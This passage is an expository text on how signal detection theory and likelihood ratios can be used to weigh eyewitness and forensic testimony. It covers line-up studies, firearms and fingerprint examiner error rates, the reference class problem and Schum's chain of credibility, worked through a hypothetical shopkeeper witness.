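Signal detection theory separately measures how well a witness can tell guilty suspects from innocent ones and how readily she says yes. It is easiest to follow for a showup, in which the police show the witness only the suspect. The strength of the match between the suspect's face and the witness's memory of the culprit varies across witnesses and suspects. In the simplest version of the theory, the strengths for guilty suspects follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and the strengths for innocent suspects follow another with the same spread and a lower average. The two distributions overlap because some innocent people look like the culprit and some witnesses hardly saw him.

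Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the guilty and innocent distributions, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the strength of match above which the witness says yes. The hit rate is the fraction of the guilty distribution above the criterion, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of the innocent distribution above it.

This makes it possible to calculate d′ from the two rates. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal distribution, in standard deviations from its average, with a proportion p of the distribution below it. Then

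d′ = z(h) − z(f)

For the shopkeeper, with h = 0.8 and f = 0.2, this is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68, and her criterion lies midway between the two averages. Suppose she becomes more cautious, though her eyesight and memory stay the same, and says yes only when the match is at least as strong as the average for a guilty man. Half of the guilty distribution lies above that point, so h falls to 0.5. The same point is 1.68 standard deviations above the innocent average, so f falls to about 0.046, the share of a normal distribution that lies that far above its average.

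| Criterion (d′ = 1.68 throughout) | h | f | Ratio if she says yes | Ratio if she says no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.09 |
| Midway | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.046 | 11 | 0.52 |

As a witness becomes stricter about saying yes, her yes becomes stronger evidence but her no becomes weaker, because a cautious witness often fails to pick a guilty man. In the earlier example, where h was 0.4 and f was 0.1, the likelihood ratio for a yes was also 4, but d′ was only 1.03, so the witness's caution made up for her poorer sight or memory.

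The police can change a witness's criterion by what they tell her. In Gronlund and Benjamin's account, a witness who is determined that somebody be punished for the crime will accept a weak match. Telling her that the suspect may not be the culprit makes her stricter, and stressing the harm of accusing an innocent person makes her stricter still. Jurors who want to estimate h and f therefore need to know both how dark the street was and what the police said to her.

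Researchers used to compare police procedures by the ratio h/f alone, which led to a long argument about whether witnesses should see the photographs together or one at a time. Kafadar recounts that showing them one at a time gave a higher ratio in early studies, but showing them together did better in later studies that also took confidence into account. A procedure can raise the ratio merely by making witnesses more cautious. In the experiment by Ayala and colleagues, the two procedures had nearly the same false-positive rate, but d′ was 1.96 when the photographs were shown together and 1.69 when they were shown one at a time.

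### Confidence and accuracy

In the simplest model of a line-up, the witness finds the face that best matches her memory and picks it if the match exceeds her criterion. She is more confident if the match also exceeds higher criteria on the same scale. This would explain why the ratio in the first table rises from 4 for a hesitant identification to 48 for a confident one.

Wixted and Mickes compared the staged-crime results with a field study of 348 real witnesses, conducted with the Houston police. The crimes were robberies, the suspects were strangers to the witnesses, and the officers who ran the line-ups did not know which person was the suspect. In the staged-crime experiment, about 97 per cent of high-confidence identifications of a suspect were correct, combining both ways of showing the photographs and assuming that half of the line-ups contained the culprit. Nobody knew for certain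 which Houston suspects were guilty, but a signal detection model fitted to the witnesses' answers gave roughly the same figure under the same assumption.

The Houston counts allow a rougher check that needs no model of memory. With high confidence, witnesses picked the suspect 71 times and a filler 17 times. In a fair line-up, an innocent suspect should attract one mistaken pick for every five picks of fillers, so 17 filler picks imply three or four innocent suspects among the 71. The true number should be lower, because some of the 17 came from line-ups that did contain the culprit. By this estimate, at least about 95 per cent of the confident identifications of suspects were right.

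These estimates depend on the line-ups being fair, and other researchers have doubted that the Houston ones were. An innocent suspect may have fitted the witness's description better than the fillers did, or the witness may already have seen his photograph on social media. Wixted and Mickes reply that 48 people given only the descriptions picked out the suspects no better than chance. They also refitted the model in a form that allowed innocent suspects to stand out, and the estimates did not change. The test with descriptions would not detect bias from a photograph seen online, but the refitted model could, though 348 decisions are not many for that purpose.

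Poor viewing conditions reduced the number of confident identifications more than their accuracy. In the experiment, a third of the participants identified a suspect with high confidence at 10 feet, but fewer than 3 per cent did at 210 feet. Of the high-confidence identifications made at 210 feet, 89 per cent were correct. Wixted and Mickes take this to mean that witnesses know when they have had a bad view and require a stronger match before saying they are sure.

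In a similar experiment by Lockamyeir and colleagues, d′ fell to 0.29 at 20 metres, which means participants could barely tell the culprit from anyone else. Only 63 per cent of their confident identifications at that distance were correct. With equal numbers of guilty and innocent suspects, 97 per cent accuracy corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 32, 89 per cent to 8 and 63 per cent to 1.7. The 63 per cent figure comes from 19 identifications by 1,194 participants, and Wixted and Mickes argue that a few careless volunteers could have produced it. Their argument is fair, but the 89 per cent figure comes from only 33 identifications.

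Newer findings are also mixed. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* (2025) describes an experiment in which children and adults watched a more realistic staged event for different lengths of time. High confidence did not predict accuracy. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* (2026) examined records from two American police agencies and found that more confident witnesses tended to identify suspects against whom there was stronger independent evidence. However, that evidence was no stronger when confidence was high than when it was moderate, and it is only a proxy for guilt. High confidence usually suggests that the identification is accurate when a witness first sees a fair line-up, but jurors cannot assume 97 per cent accuracy in every case.

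The word "first" matters because confidence can grow after the test. In 1984 Jennifer Thompson, a student in North Carolina who had been raped, hesitated between two photographs and then chose Ronald Cotton's, saying "I think this is the guy." According to Kafadar, a detective asked if she was sure, and she said she was positive and asked whether she had done well. She then saw a live line-up in which Cotton was the only person whose photograph she had also been shown. By the trial she was "100% sure". DNA evidence cleared Cotton in 1995. The experiments measure confidence at the first test rather than in court, and her first words would have placed her much lower on the scale.

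### How many line-ups contain the culprit

The figure of 97 per cent assumes that half of all suspects in line-ups are guilty. If the true proportion is lower, a smaller share of identifications will be correct, as with the blue cabs. This proportion is also a possible source for a prior, discussed later, but it has to be estimated without knowing whether any particular suspect in the files is guilty.

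Comparing picks of suspects with picks of fillers helps to estimate how many suspects were guilty. If every suspect were innocent and every line-up fair, suspects would receive about a sixth of the picks at every level of confidence. In Houston they received 15 of the 69 low-confidence picks, which is not far from a sixth, but 71 of the 88 high-confidence picks. Guilty suspects must account for most of the excess. Its size depends on both how many suspects are guilty and how well witnesses remember them, so the model also uses the spread of picks across confidence levels and the number of witnesses who picked nobody. If guilty suspects were common and memories weak, many witnesses would pick the suspect hesitantly, whereas if guilty suspects were rarer and memories strong, some witnesses would pick confidently and many others would pick a filler or nobody. The Houston answers fitted the second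 pattern better, and the model estimated that 35 per cent of the line-ups contained the culprit.

In *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt* (2020), Cohen, Starns and colleagues tested the method on 10,137 decisions from 13 experiments. They knew which suspects were guilty but did not give the model this information. When they drew samples of 1,000 decisions and varied the proportion of guilty suspects from 20 to 80 per cent, the estimates followed the true values. However, the middle 80 per cent of the estimates covered a range 15 to 20 percentage points wide, and the estimates were too high when the true proportion was low.

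Unfair line-ups caused much worse errors. In one experiment in which the suspects stood out from the fillers, the model estimated that close to 100 per cent of suspects were guilty, regardless of the true proportion. When the staged culprit had a visible weapon, the model's estimate was too low.

Wixted and Mickes repeated the exercise with data from the experiment by Ayala and colleagues. The model's estimates were 45 per cent where the true figure was 50, and 60 per cent where it was 61. When they mixed the data so that 35 per cent of the suspects were guilty, the estimates were 32 per cent for photographs shown together and 37 per cent for photographs shown in sequence. These are good results, but they come from line-ups that were certainly fair.

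The Houston estimate is the only one Wixted and Mickes know of for a real police force. It is based on a third as many decisions as each of Cohen and colleagues' samples, so its margin of error is probably more than ten percentage points either way. The estimate could be too low because most of the Houston robbers had weapons, or too high because of the general tendency to overestimate low proportions. If 35 per cent is right, accuracy in the combined staged-crime data would fall from 97 to between 94 and 95 per cent for confident identifications, and from 79 to 68 per cent for hesitant ones.

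### Forensic examiners and the answer "inconclusive"

Forensic examiners are witnesses too, because they report events that the jury did not see, such as a particular gun firing a bullet. Researchers can measure how often such reports are right. In a black-box study, they record examiners' conclusions without considering how the examiners reached them, according to the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency.

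In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (2022), Monson, Smith and Peters gave 173 volunteer examiners 8,640 comparisons in total, half of bullets and half of cartridge cases. The researchers worked at the FBI's laboratory but excluded the FBI's examiners, and they chose guns and ammunition that would make the comparisons difficult. Each set contained one questioned item and two from a known gun. Examiners could declare an identification (the same gun fired all three items), an elimination, or one of three grades of inconclusive. The results for bullets, leaving out sets that examiners found unsuitable or recorded improperly, were as follows.

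| Examiner's answer | Same gun (1,405 sets) | Different guns (2,842 sets) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 76.6% | 0.70% | 109 |
| Inconclusive, some agreement | 9.0% | 9.4% | 0.96 |
| Inconclusive, neither | 8.9% | 29.8% | 0.30 |
| Inconclusive, some disagreement | 2.6% | 26.2% | 0.10 |
| Elimination | 2.9% | 33.8% | 0.09 |

When the guns were different, examiners wrongly declared an identification 20 times and gave an inconclusive answer 1,861 times. The false-positive rate is 0.7 per cent if inconclusive answers count towards the total but not as errors, 2 per cent if they are left out, and 66 per cent if they count as errors. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (2025) compared several studies and found that the published error rates were much smaller than "failure rates" that take inconclusive answers into account,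 and that the size of the difference varied greatly between studies.

Some writers hold that an inconclusive answer can never be an error, because it makes no claim about the gun. Others, including the psychologist Nicholas Scurich, reply that it can be one when the marks are clear enough to support a definite answer. For a court that has heard an identification, the dispute matters less than it seems, because f counts only reports of a match, and an inconclusive answer is a different report with its own likelihood ratio. In the table, the first grade of inconclusive is almost useless as evidence, while the third counts against a match nearly as strongly as an elimination. Swofford and colleagues recommended keeping the full table instead of reducing it to an error rate, according to *Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings*, a reply to their 2024 paper.

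The full table can't correct for examiners who behave differently when they know they are being tested. Houston's forensic laboratory slips mock cases into its examiners' ordinary work. The science magazine Undark (2026) reported that examiners who spotted a mock case gave more inconclusive answers and fewer definite ones. In signal detection terms, they adopted a stricter criterion. If examiners in open studies do the same, the measured f will be lower than the f in casework. Monson and colleagues' volunteers knew they were in a study, so their measured f may be too low. But their comparisons were also unusually hard, which would tend to make it too high, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

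A commercial proficiency test in 2023 produced a far worse result. Scurich and Albright (2026) report in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that examiners compared bullets from a known gun with four bullets fired from other guns. One came from an obviously different type of gun, and nearly every examiner eliminated it. For the other three, 19 per cent of the answers were false identifications and almost half were inconclusive. Leaving out the inconclusive answers raises the false-positive rate to more than a third.

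Some examiners had assumed that at least one bullet must match, and the bullets in some test kits carried much poorer marks than those in others. The test therefore shows that f can be many times higher than 0.7 per cent when examiners wrongly expect a match and the bullets are poorly marked, but not that a fifth of all firearms identifications are false. Scurich and Albright recommend asking examiners for a confidence rating with every answer, as eyewitness researchers do, so that analysts can estimate each examiner's sensitivity separately from their caution.

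Very low false-positive rates are also hard to measure precisely, because the estimates depend on a few mistakes. In the study by Monson and colleagues, four fifths of the examiners made no errors with bullets. After allowing for differences between examiners, the study gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 1.4 per cent for the false-positive rate with bullets. If the hit rate is held at 76.6 per cent, the likelihood ratio of an identification could be from about 54 to 250.

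*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reports that 156 fingerprint examiners correctly identified 62.6 per cent of matching pairs and wrongly identified 0.2 per cent of non-matching ones. An identification was therefore roughly 300 times as likely for a matching pair as for a non-matching one. But one participant made most of the false identifications, so the group's rate overstates how often most of the examiners make this error and greatly understates how often that participant does. Biedermann argues in *Distinguishing exogenously and endogenously defined reliability from individual report accuracy* (2025) that no such rate is by itself the accuracy of a particular report.

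### What laboratory rates leave out

Participants in a staged crime are usually students or online volunteers who know that nobody is in danger or will go to prison. Kafadar lists stress, weapons, distractions and the time between the crime and the report among the factors that affect real identifications, and doubts that a laboratory can reproduce the stress. The Houston study is somewhat reassuring, since confident victims of real robberies seem to have been accurate. But according to Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, about a third of real witnesses mistakenly pick a filler even when the police follow the recommended procedures, and in Houston 104 of 348 did.

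The way the police choose witnesses and suspects can distort the rates in both directions. They may hold line-ups mainly for witnesses who say they had a good view, which would explain why d′ for photographs shown together was 2.93 in Houston and only 1.96 in the experiment. They may also choose a suspect because he resembles a publicised picture of the culprit, and an innocent man chosen that way is more likely than the others in the line-up to be picked by mistake. In the unfair line-ups that caused errors in Cohen and colleagues' model, the six photographs were equivalent to fewer than two plausible candidates. If an innocent suspect received half of the mistaken picks in the first table instead of a sixth, f would rise from 0.07 to 0.20, and the overall likelihood ratio would fall from 9.5 to about 3.

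None of these experiments measures deliberate lying, because the participants have no reason to lie, so its probability has to be estimated from ancillary evidence about the witness herself. Even a small chance of lying can matter more than all the other sources of error. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a witness has decided to accuse the suspect regardless of what she saw. Her false-positive rate is then at least 0.1, so her likelihood ratio can't exceed 10 however good her eyesight. Allowing for this would raise the strict witness's h from 0.5 to 0.55 and her f from 0.046 to 0.14, which would lower her ratio from 11 to 3.9.

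## Judging the particular witness

Experiments give h and f for a group of people, so the jurors still have to decide how well those rates fit the shopkeeper. She is over sixty, she has served the accused in her shop for years, and she may have a reason to want him convicted. Like von Mises's Mr X, she belongs to several groups, whose members may make mistakes at very different rates.

### One witness in several classes

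Philosophers call the group that supplies a frequency a reference class. In the invented results below, researchers tested each group at thirty metres at night, with the man present in half the trials. The last column gives the probability that the accused was in the street, starting from prior odds of 1 to 4.

| Group | Trials of each kind | h | f | Likelihood ratio | Probability of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
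| All adults | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Adults over sixty | 200 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 0.38 |
| Adults who knew the man | 200 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Adults over sixty who knew the man | 10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.67 |

The shopkeeper belongs to all four groups, so the jurors could arrive at anything from 0.38 to 0.71. Even large samples of older people and of acquaintances would not settle the rates for older acquaintances. The Victorian logician John Venn showed why with an imaginary example. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures could be true whether nearly all English patients with tuberculosis recovered there or nearly all died, so a doctor who knew only these figures could not tell whether such a patient should go.

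Describing the witness more fully soon stops helping, because each detail shrinks the class of people who fit the description. *Conceptualizing Credibility of Testimony*, an essay on how people can justify relying on what others tell them, gives the example of a news agency's report about the bombing of Kosovo, received between 8.30 and 8.35 on a particular morning in 1999. Only one report fits that description, so nobody can take a sample. Likewise, the class of people exactly like the shopkeeper, looking out of that window at that moment, has one member. The jurors could work out its error rate only if they already knew whether she was right.

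Treating probability as a degree of belief does not avoid the difficulty. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that subjective accounts face some version of it, as does every account of probability informative enough to guide reasoning. A juror who says that 0.5 is only a degree of belief must still decide which of the four rows should influence it. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, made a similar reply to a proposal that doctors treat probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. On this view, the hard part is deciding which objective considerations should determine the belief.

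### From group rates to a judgment

Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The narrowest class in the table is older people who knew the man, but ten trials of each kind are probably too few, because one more mistake would raise f from 0.1 to 0.2 and halve the likelihood ratio. Without that row, the rule leaves two overlapping classes, neither narrower than the other, with ratios of 2.5 and 10. In such cases, Reichenbach advised drawing no conclusion until somebody had collected more data on the overlap. A jury can't wait for more data as a researcher can, because it has to reach a verdict on the evidence it has.

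Statisticians often pool the classes instead, starting from the rate in the wider group and adjusting it with results from the narrower one. Suppose a juror gives the rates for all adults as much weight as twenty earlier trials of each kind. Four false reports in those twenty and one in the ten trials with older acquaintances make five in thirty, so f is about 0.17. The hit rate stays at 0.8, and the ratio is 4.8. One more false report in those ten trials would lower the ratio only to 4. How much weight the wider group deserves depends on how much the groups really differ, which researchers can estimate when they have tested many groups or many people.

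*A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019) applied this idea to 169 forensic examiners, each of whom had made about a hundred comparisons. One examiner had made a single false identification of a certain kind and received the highest estimated rate for that error. The estimate was still well below the examiner's raw rate because the other 168 examiners' results lowered it. This adjustment is sensible when one mistake may be bad luck, but it would be too generous to an examiner like the one in the fingerprint study described earlier, who made most of the group's false identifications.

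Pooling works best for someone who has many cases to judge. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert argue that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem across many predictions but cannot solve it for one individual. If two methods give different probabilities for thousands of people, the outcomes for those people will show that at least one method is wrong. The jurors can't run this test because they have only one shopkeeper to consider and may never learn the outcome.

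Legal scholars disagree about whether a calculation that depends on judgment is still worth doing. Allen and Pardo (2007), in *The Problematic Value of Mathematical Models of Evidence*, examined attempts to put numbers on several kinds of evidence, including the bad-character evidence that lawyers use to discredit witnesses. They concluded that such models explain much less about the value of evidence than their designers suppose. Dale Nance agreed in *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007) that reference class problems are everywhere, but replied that modelers never assumed each item of evidence has one correct class. Someone has to choose a class, and a formal analysis can then show what follows from that choice.

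Nance's reply preserves the arithmetic, but it doesn't explain what makes one choice better than another. *Conceptualizing Credibility of Testimony* suggests an answer using the example of a railway timetable. A passenger who has always found the timetable accurate can reasonably trust it today. After a new company takes over the line, that record still counts only if the company plans and runs its trains in the same way. A past success rate applies to a new report to the extent that the same causes produce both. The jurors should therefore ask why older people did worse in the trials. If the reason was poor night vision, and an optician found that the shopkeeper's is excellent, they should give little weight to the lower rate for her age group.

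Group rates are more useful in some cases than in others. After the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme was murdered in 1986, his widow identified a suspect, and courts considered whether leading comments by police officers could have caused the identification. General research on memory bears directly on that question, but much less on the Hossbach memorandum, a German colonel's record of a November 1937 conference at which Hitler described his plans for war. Colonel Hossbach finished writing it five days later, and only a copy of a copy survives. No useful class of similar documents exists, so historians have to examine each step between the conference and the surviving text.

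### What can go wrong between the event and the report

For an ordinary witness, those steps run from the event to her senses, from her senses to a belief, and from the belief to a statement. In *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence*, Schum derives three attributes of credibility from them. Veracity is whether the witness believes what she says. Objectivity is whether she based that belief on the evidence of her senses rather than on what she expected or wanted to be true. Observational sensitivity is how good her senses were in the conditions at the time. A juror works through the steps in reverse, from the witness's statement back to the event.

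Schum took this sequence from an old definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which many philosophers reject because of counterexamples. The scheme can work without the definition, since a juror needs only a list of the ways a report can go wrong. The scheme also fits legal practice well. Schum searched more than fifty treatises on evidence and found 24 questions that lawyers ask about a witness's credibility. All concerned at least one of the three attributes, and most concerned only one.

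Competence is separate from credibility. A witness is competent if she was in a position to observe the event (access) and could make sense of what she observed and describe it coherently (understanding). Schum quotes a legal dictionary on who judges each: "competency is for the court, credibility is for the jury." He complains that intelligence reports often confuse the two by recommending a source because the source "had good access", even though someone who watched the whole event can still lie about it.

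The table shows what kinds of ancillary evidence might bear on each question about the shopkeeper.

| Attribute | Question | Evidence that would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Veracity | Does she believe that he was there? | A grudge, a bribe or a threat; past dishonesty; a different story told earlier |
| Objectivity | Does she believe it because of what she saw? | A habit of seeing him at that hour; a strong wish for a conviction; police officers mentioning his name first |
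| Observational sensitivity | How well could she see? | An eye test; the distance and the street lamp; how long she looked; tiredness, drink or distraction |
| Access | Was she in a position to see the street? | A phone record that places her elsewhere; a van parked across the window |
| Understanding | Could she make sense of it and describe it? | Confusion or illness at the time; whether she can give a coherent account |

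Some evidence bears on several questions. If the shopkeeper first told the police that she had seen nobody, she may be lying now, or she may have come to believe something different since. Memory is not one of the three attributes, but Schum does not regard his chain as final, and he accepts that a critic could add a step between what a witness believed at the time and what she believes in court. Adding a step is worthwhile if there is evidence about it, such as a long delay or a conversation with another witness.

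Lack of access damages a report more completely than anything else on the list. If the shopkeeper was in the cellar and made up her story, she would have told it whether or not the accused was outside, so h equals f and the likelihood ratio is 1. This is why it mattered in the Sacco and Vanzetti murder trial that a colleague said the prosecution witness Pelser was under a workbench during the shooting.

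Every step in the chain also relies on a generalisation, such as "people who testify that they saw something usually believe it". *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1*, a blog post that applies Schum's work to ancient history, describes his proposed method for checking whether a generalisation holds for a particular witness. The method, which he adapted from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, is to look for evidence that this witness is an exception. A juror might ask whether the shopkeeper had quarrelled with the accused, whether anyone had paid her, and whether she had changed her story. The more of these tests her testimony passes, the stronger the support for applying the generalisation to her. If nobody has tested her testimony, the support is weak, even if the generalisation is true of people in general.

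This is a good way to use evidence about one person, but it produces a ranking rather than a number. A juror who wants h and f still has to turn "she passed four tests out of five" into a probability that she is lying, without a formula for doing so. The juror can at least calculate what any given probability would imply.

### Calculating h and f from their parts

Suppose the jurors think that the shopkeeper would believe the accused was there 90 per cent of the time if he was, and 10 per cent of the time if he was not. Suppose also that there is a 5 per cent chance that she states the opposite of what she believes, whatever that is and whether or not it is right. She can then report his presence either by believing it and speaking honestly, or by believing the opposite and lying:

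h = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86

f = 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.095 + 0.045 = 0.14

The likelihood ratio falls from 9 for her senses alone to about 6.1 for her testimony. With prior odds of 1 to 4, the probability that the accused was there falls from 0.69 to 0.61. Nearly a third of her false reports would now come from occasions when she saw correctly that he wasn't there and lied.

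Testimony can be less credible than the weakest of the three attributes, although *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* concludes that it is as credible as the weakest one. If the witness's senses were perfect and she lied 5 per cent of the time, the ratio would be 0.95/0.05, or 19. If she never lied and only her senses were at fault, it would be 9, and with both faults it is lower still.

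The direction of a lie matters as much as its probability. If the shopkeeper has a grudge against the accused, she might lie to incriminate him but never to protect him. With the same 5 per cent chance of lying, h is 0.905, f is 0.145 and the ratio is 6.2. If she is his friend, she might lie to protect him but not to incriminate him. Then h is 0.855 and f is 0.095, so the ratio is still 9. Her friendship makes her less likely to report him, but it doesn't weaken the report if she makes it. Jurors who learn only that she has "a motive to lie" therefore don't know whether to lower the ratio.

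The same calculation can include a lapse of objectivity. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that she barely looked and formed her belief from expectation, in which case she would believe he was there 70 per cent of the time, whether or not he was. The probability that she believes he was there is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.88 if he was and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16 if he was not. Allowing again for the 5 per cent chance of lying in either direction gives an h of 0.84, an f of 0.19 and a ratio of about 4.3.

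When testimony is second-hand, the jurors must consider the veracity, objectivity and sensitivity of each person in the chain. If the shopkeeper did not testify but told a customer what she saw, the customer could mishear or misreport her. Suppose the shopkeeper's rates are 0.86 and 0.14 as before, and the customer's rates for reporting that she said it are the same. Then h is 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14, or 0.76, f is 0.24, and the ratio drops from 6.1 to 3.2. The ratio can't be high unless the jurors have some reason to trust the person who claims to have seen the event. But a ratio slightly above 1 is still some evidence, so the same blog post goes too far when it calls second-hand evidence worthless if nobody knows how credible the original source was.

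### "The numbers are invented"

The 5 per cent and the 10 per cent did not come from an experiment, so a critic can fairly ask why the jurors should believe a result calculated from them. Jurors would still be guessing if they refused to use numbers, because a juror who finds the shopkeeper "fairly convincing" has also judged her honesty and eyesight, without saying so. But a single invented figure can look more certain than it is, so jurors should try the range of values they think reasonable for each input and see how the answer changes. The table does this for the first version of the calculation, changing one input at a time and keeping the prior odds at 1 to 4.

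| Input | Range | Likelihood ratio | Probability of E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes he was there when he was | 0.80 to 0.95 | 5.5 to 6.5 | 0.58 to 0.62 |
| Believes he was there when he wasn't | 0.20 to 0.05 | 3.7 to 9.1 | 0.48 to 0.69 |
| States the opposite of what she believes | 0.15 to 0.01 | 3.5 to 8.3 | 0.47 to 0.67 |
| All three at their worst or best | | 2.4 to 15.9 | 0.38 to 0.80 |

The jurors would gain very little by finding out exactly how often she notices people who are there. Evidence about how often she mistakes one man for another, or about whether she is honest, would be far more useful. The table also shows that her report raises the probability above 0.2 for every combination of these figures but never brings it near certainty.

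Schum used the same technique on much larger problems and found that big changes in some inputs hardly affected the result, while very small changes in others changed it greatly. The result is often sensitive to the witness's false-positive rate. Few people could say from experience whether that rate is 0.01 or 0.001, but the choice changes the likelihood ratio tenfold.

When jurors can't decide between two values of f, they should average the rates, not the ratios. Suppose h is 0.9 and f is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.1, which would give ratios of 900 and 9. The average of the two rates is 0.0505, so the ratio is 0.9/0.0505, or about 18. This is much closer to 9 than to 900 because most false reports would come from error-prone witnesses.

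The same reasoning applies when an expert supplies a likelihood ratio in person. In *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022), a forensic examiner states how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis, and the recipient treats that statement as evidence with its own likelihood ratio, which the recipient must judge. In the paper's worked example, the recipient knows little about the examiner's performance, so even an extreme figure hardly changes the recipient's opinion. The exact result depends on the recipient's starting assumptions, but the general lesson is sound, because an examiner who claims a ratio of a million may simply tend to make large claims. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024) adds results from tests with known answers, which reduce the recipient's uncertainty about how much the examiner's statements are worth.

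### Evidence about witnesses comes from witnesses

Giving a range also requires reasons, and many of them come from other people. Schum and the statistician Jay Kadane sorted 395 items of evidence from the Sacco and Vanzetti case and classed 231 as ancillary. Much of the ancillary evidence was itself testimony. If jurors need evidence about the shopkeeper before they can rely on her, they also seem to need evidence about the neighbour who says the street lamp was out, then about whoever vouches for the neighbour, and so on without end.

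The philosopher David Hume hoped to stop the regress at personal experience. He thought people trust testimony because they have observed that it usually agrees with the facts. C. A. J. Coady, also a philosopher, objected that hardly anyone has checked enough testimony against the facts. *Conceptualizing Credibility of Testimony* goes further and argues that nobody could check all testimony without relying on other testimony. Anyone who tried would have to be their own historian and psychologist of memory, and know every subject on which people give evidence. This seems right, so jurors can't expect to reach a point where they depend on nobody's word.

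Such reasoning is not always circular. Checking the shopkeeper's story against the neighbour's is circular only if we trust the neighbour because the shopkeeper vouches for him. The same essay describes a circle of this kind in a dispute about memories of childhood abuse that emerge in therapy. People who believe that such abuse is common among patients tend to find the reports credible, and then count the reports as evidence that it is common. Sceptics can reason in the same circular way to the opposite conclusion. Evidence from outside the circle helps, such as experiments on how easily suggestion alters memory.

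A juror can reasonably stop when further evidence could not change the answer enough to matter. Suppose that with the lamp out, the shopkeeper's senses would have a hit rate of only 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.4, instead of 0.9 and 0.1. Allowing for the 5 per cent chance of lying, her likelihood ratio is 6.1 if the lamp was working and 1.4 if it was out. The lamp fails one night in ten, and the neighbour says it failed that night. If his hit rate is 0.9 and his false-positive rate is 0.05, his report multiplies the odds on a failure by 18, from 1:9 to 2:1. Provided the lamp was no more likely to fail if the accused was there, the jurors can average the shopkeeper's rates over the two possibilities, giving two thirds of the weight to a failed lamp. Her hit rate h becomes 0.68 and her false-positive rate f becomes 0.32, and the probability that the accused was in the street is 0.35.

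Suppose someone casts doubt on the neighbour, and the jurors double his false-positive rate to 0.1. The probability that the accused was there rises only to 0.40. Someone else might attack the person who cast the doubt, and so on, but the lamp was either working or out. If the other inputs stay the same, no testimony about the lamp, or about the people who testify about it, can move the probability below 0.26 or above 0.61. If the jurors need a probability of 0.9 before they will rely on the accused's presence, they can stop hearing evidence about the lamp, because its state makes no difference to their decision.

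If they need only a probability above 0.5, the lamp is decisive and they should keep investigating, preferably without calling more people to vouch for one another. They could look for the council's repair log. A person wrote that too and may have got the date wrong, but a clerk who logged the fault before the shooting had no reason to lie about it.

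## Calculating a probability from one report

Suppose that after hearing about the shopkeeper's eyesight and honesty, the jurors settle on a hit rate (h) of 0.8 and a false-positive rate (f) of 0.1. Her report then has a likelihood ratio, h/f, of 8 for the accused's presence in the street. But the jury has to decide whether he fired the shot, and her report bears on that only through his presence there.

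### From the event to the hypothesis

To find the likelihood ratio for H, the jurors need the probability that she makes her report if he fired the shot, P(E*|H), and if he did not, P(E*|not-H). If he fired it, either he was in the street and she reports it correctly, or he was somewhere else and she reports his presence falsely:

P(E*|H) = P(E|H) × h + P(not-E|H) × f

Since P(not-E|H) is 1 − P(E|H), the right-hand side equals P(E|H)(h − f) + f. The same steps work for not-H, and dividing one result by the other gives

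L = [P(E|H)(h − f) + f] / [P(E|not-H)(h − f) + f]

Schum gives this formula for Pelser, the witness who said he saw Sacco at the scene of the murder. It assumes that h and f are the same whether or not the accused is guilty.

P(E|H) is the probability that the accused was in the street if he fired the shot. If the shot must have come from the street, this is 1, and Schum uses 1 for Sacco for the same reason. P(E|not-H) is the probability that the accused was there if somebody else fired, which depends on how often he goes there for innocent reasons. Let it be 0.05. The difference h − f is how much his presence raises the probability that she reports it. The f added to the top and bottom is the probability that she would report it even if he was not there. With these figures,

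L = (1 × 0.7 + 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.1) = 0.8 / 0.135 = 5.9

For a perfect witness, h is 1 and f is 0, so L is P(E|H)/P(E|not-H), or 20, which is the force of his presence itself. If h equals f, the numerator and denominator both reduce to f, and L is 1. L can never exceed h/f, which is 8 here. It would reach that limit only if the accused was certain to be there if guilty and certain not to be if innocent, because a report of his presence would then amount to a report of his guilt. Schum and Martin conclude that a chain of this kind cannot be stronger than its weakest link. Here it is weaker, since 5.9 is below both 8 and 20.

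If the prior odds on guilt are 1 to 9, a probability of 0.1, her report raises the probability of guilt to 0.40. Calculating first the probability that he was in the street, and then the probability that he fired, gives the same answer. Before her report, the probability that he was in the street is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.145, and her report raises it to 0.58. If he was there, the probability that he fired is 0.1/0.145, or 0.69, and if he was not there, he didn't fire. The probability that he fired is therefore 0.58 × 0.69, or 0.40.

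Two shortcuts give the wrong answer. A juror who multiplies the odds on guilt by 8 gets a probability of guilt of 0.47. A juror who finds it more probable than not that the defendant was there, and then treats his presence as certain, gets 0.69. The barrister in *Re D* proposed this second method.

### The effect of false positives

The table changes h and f while keeping the other figures the same.

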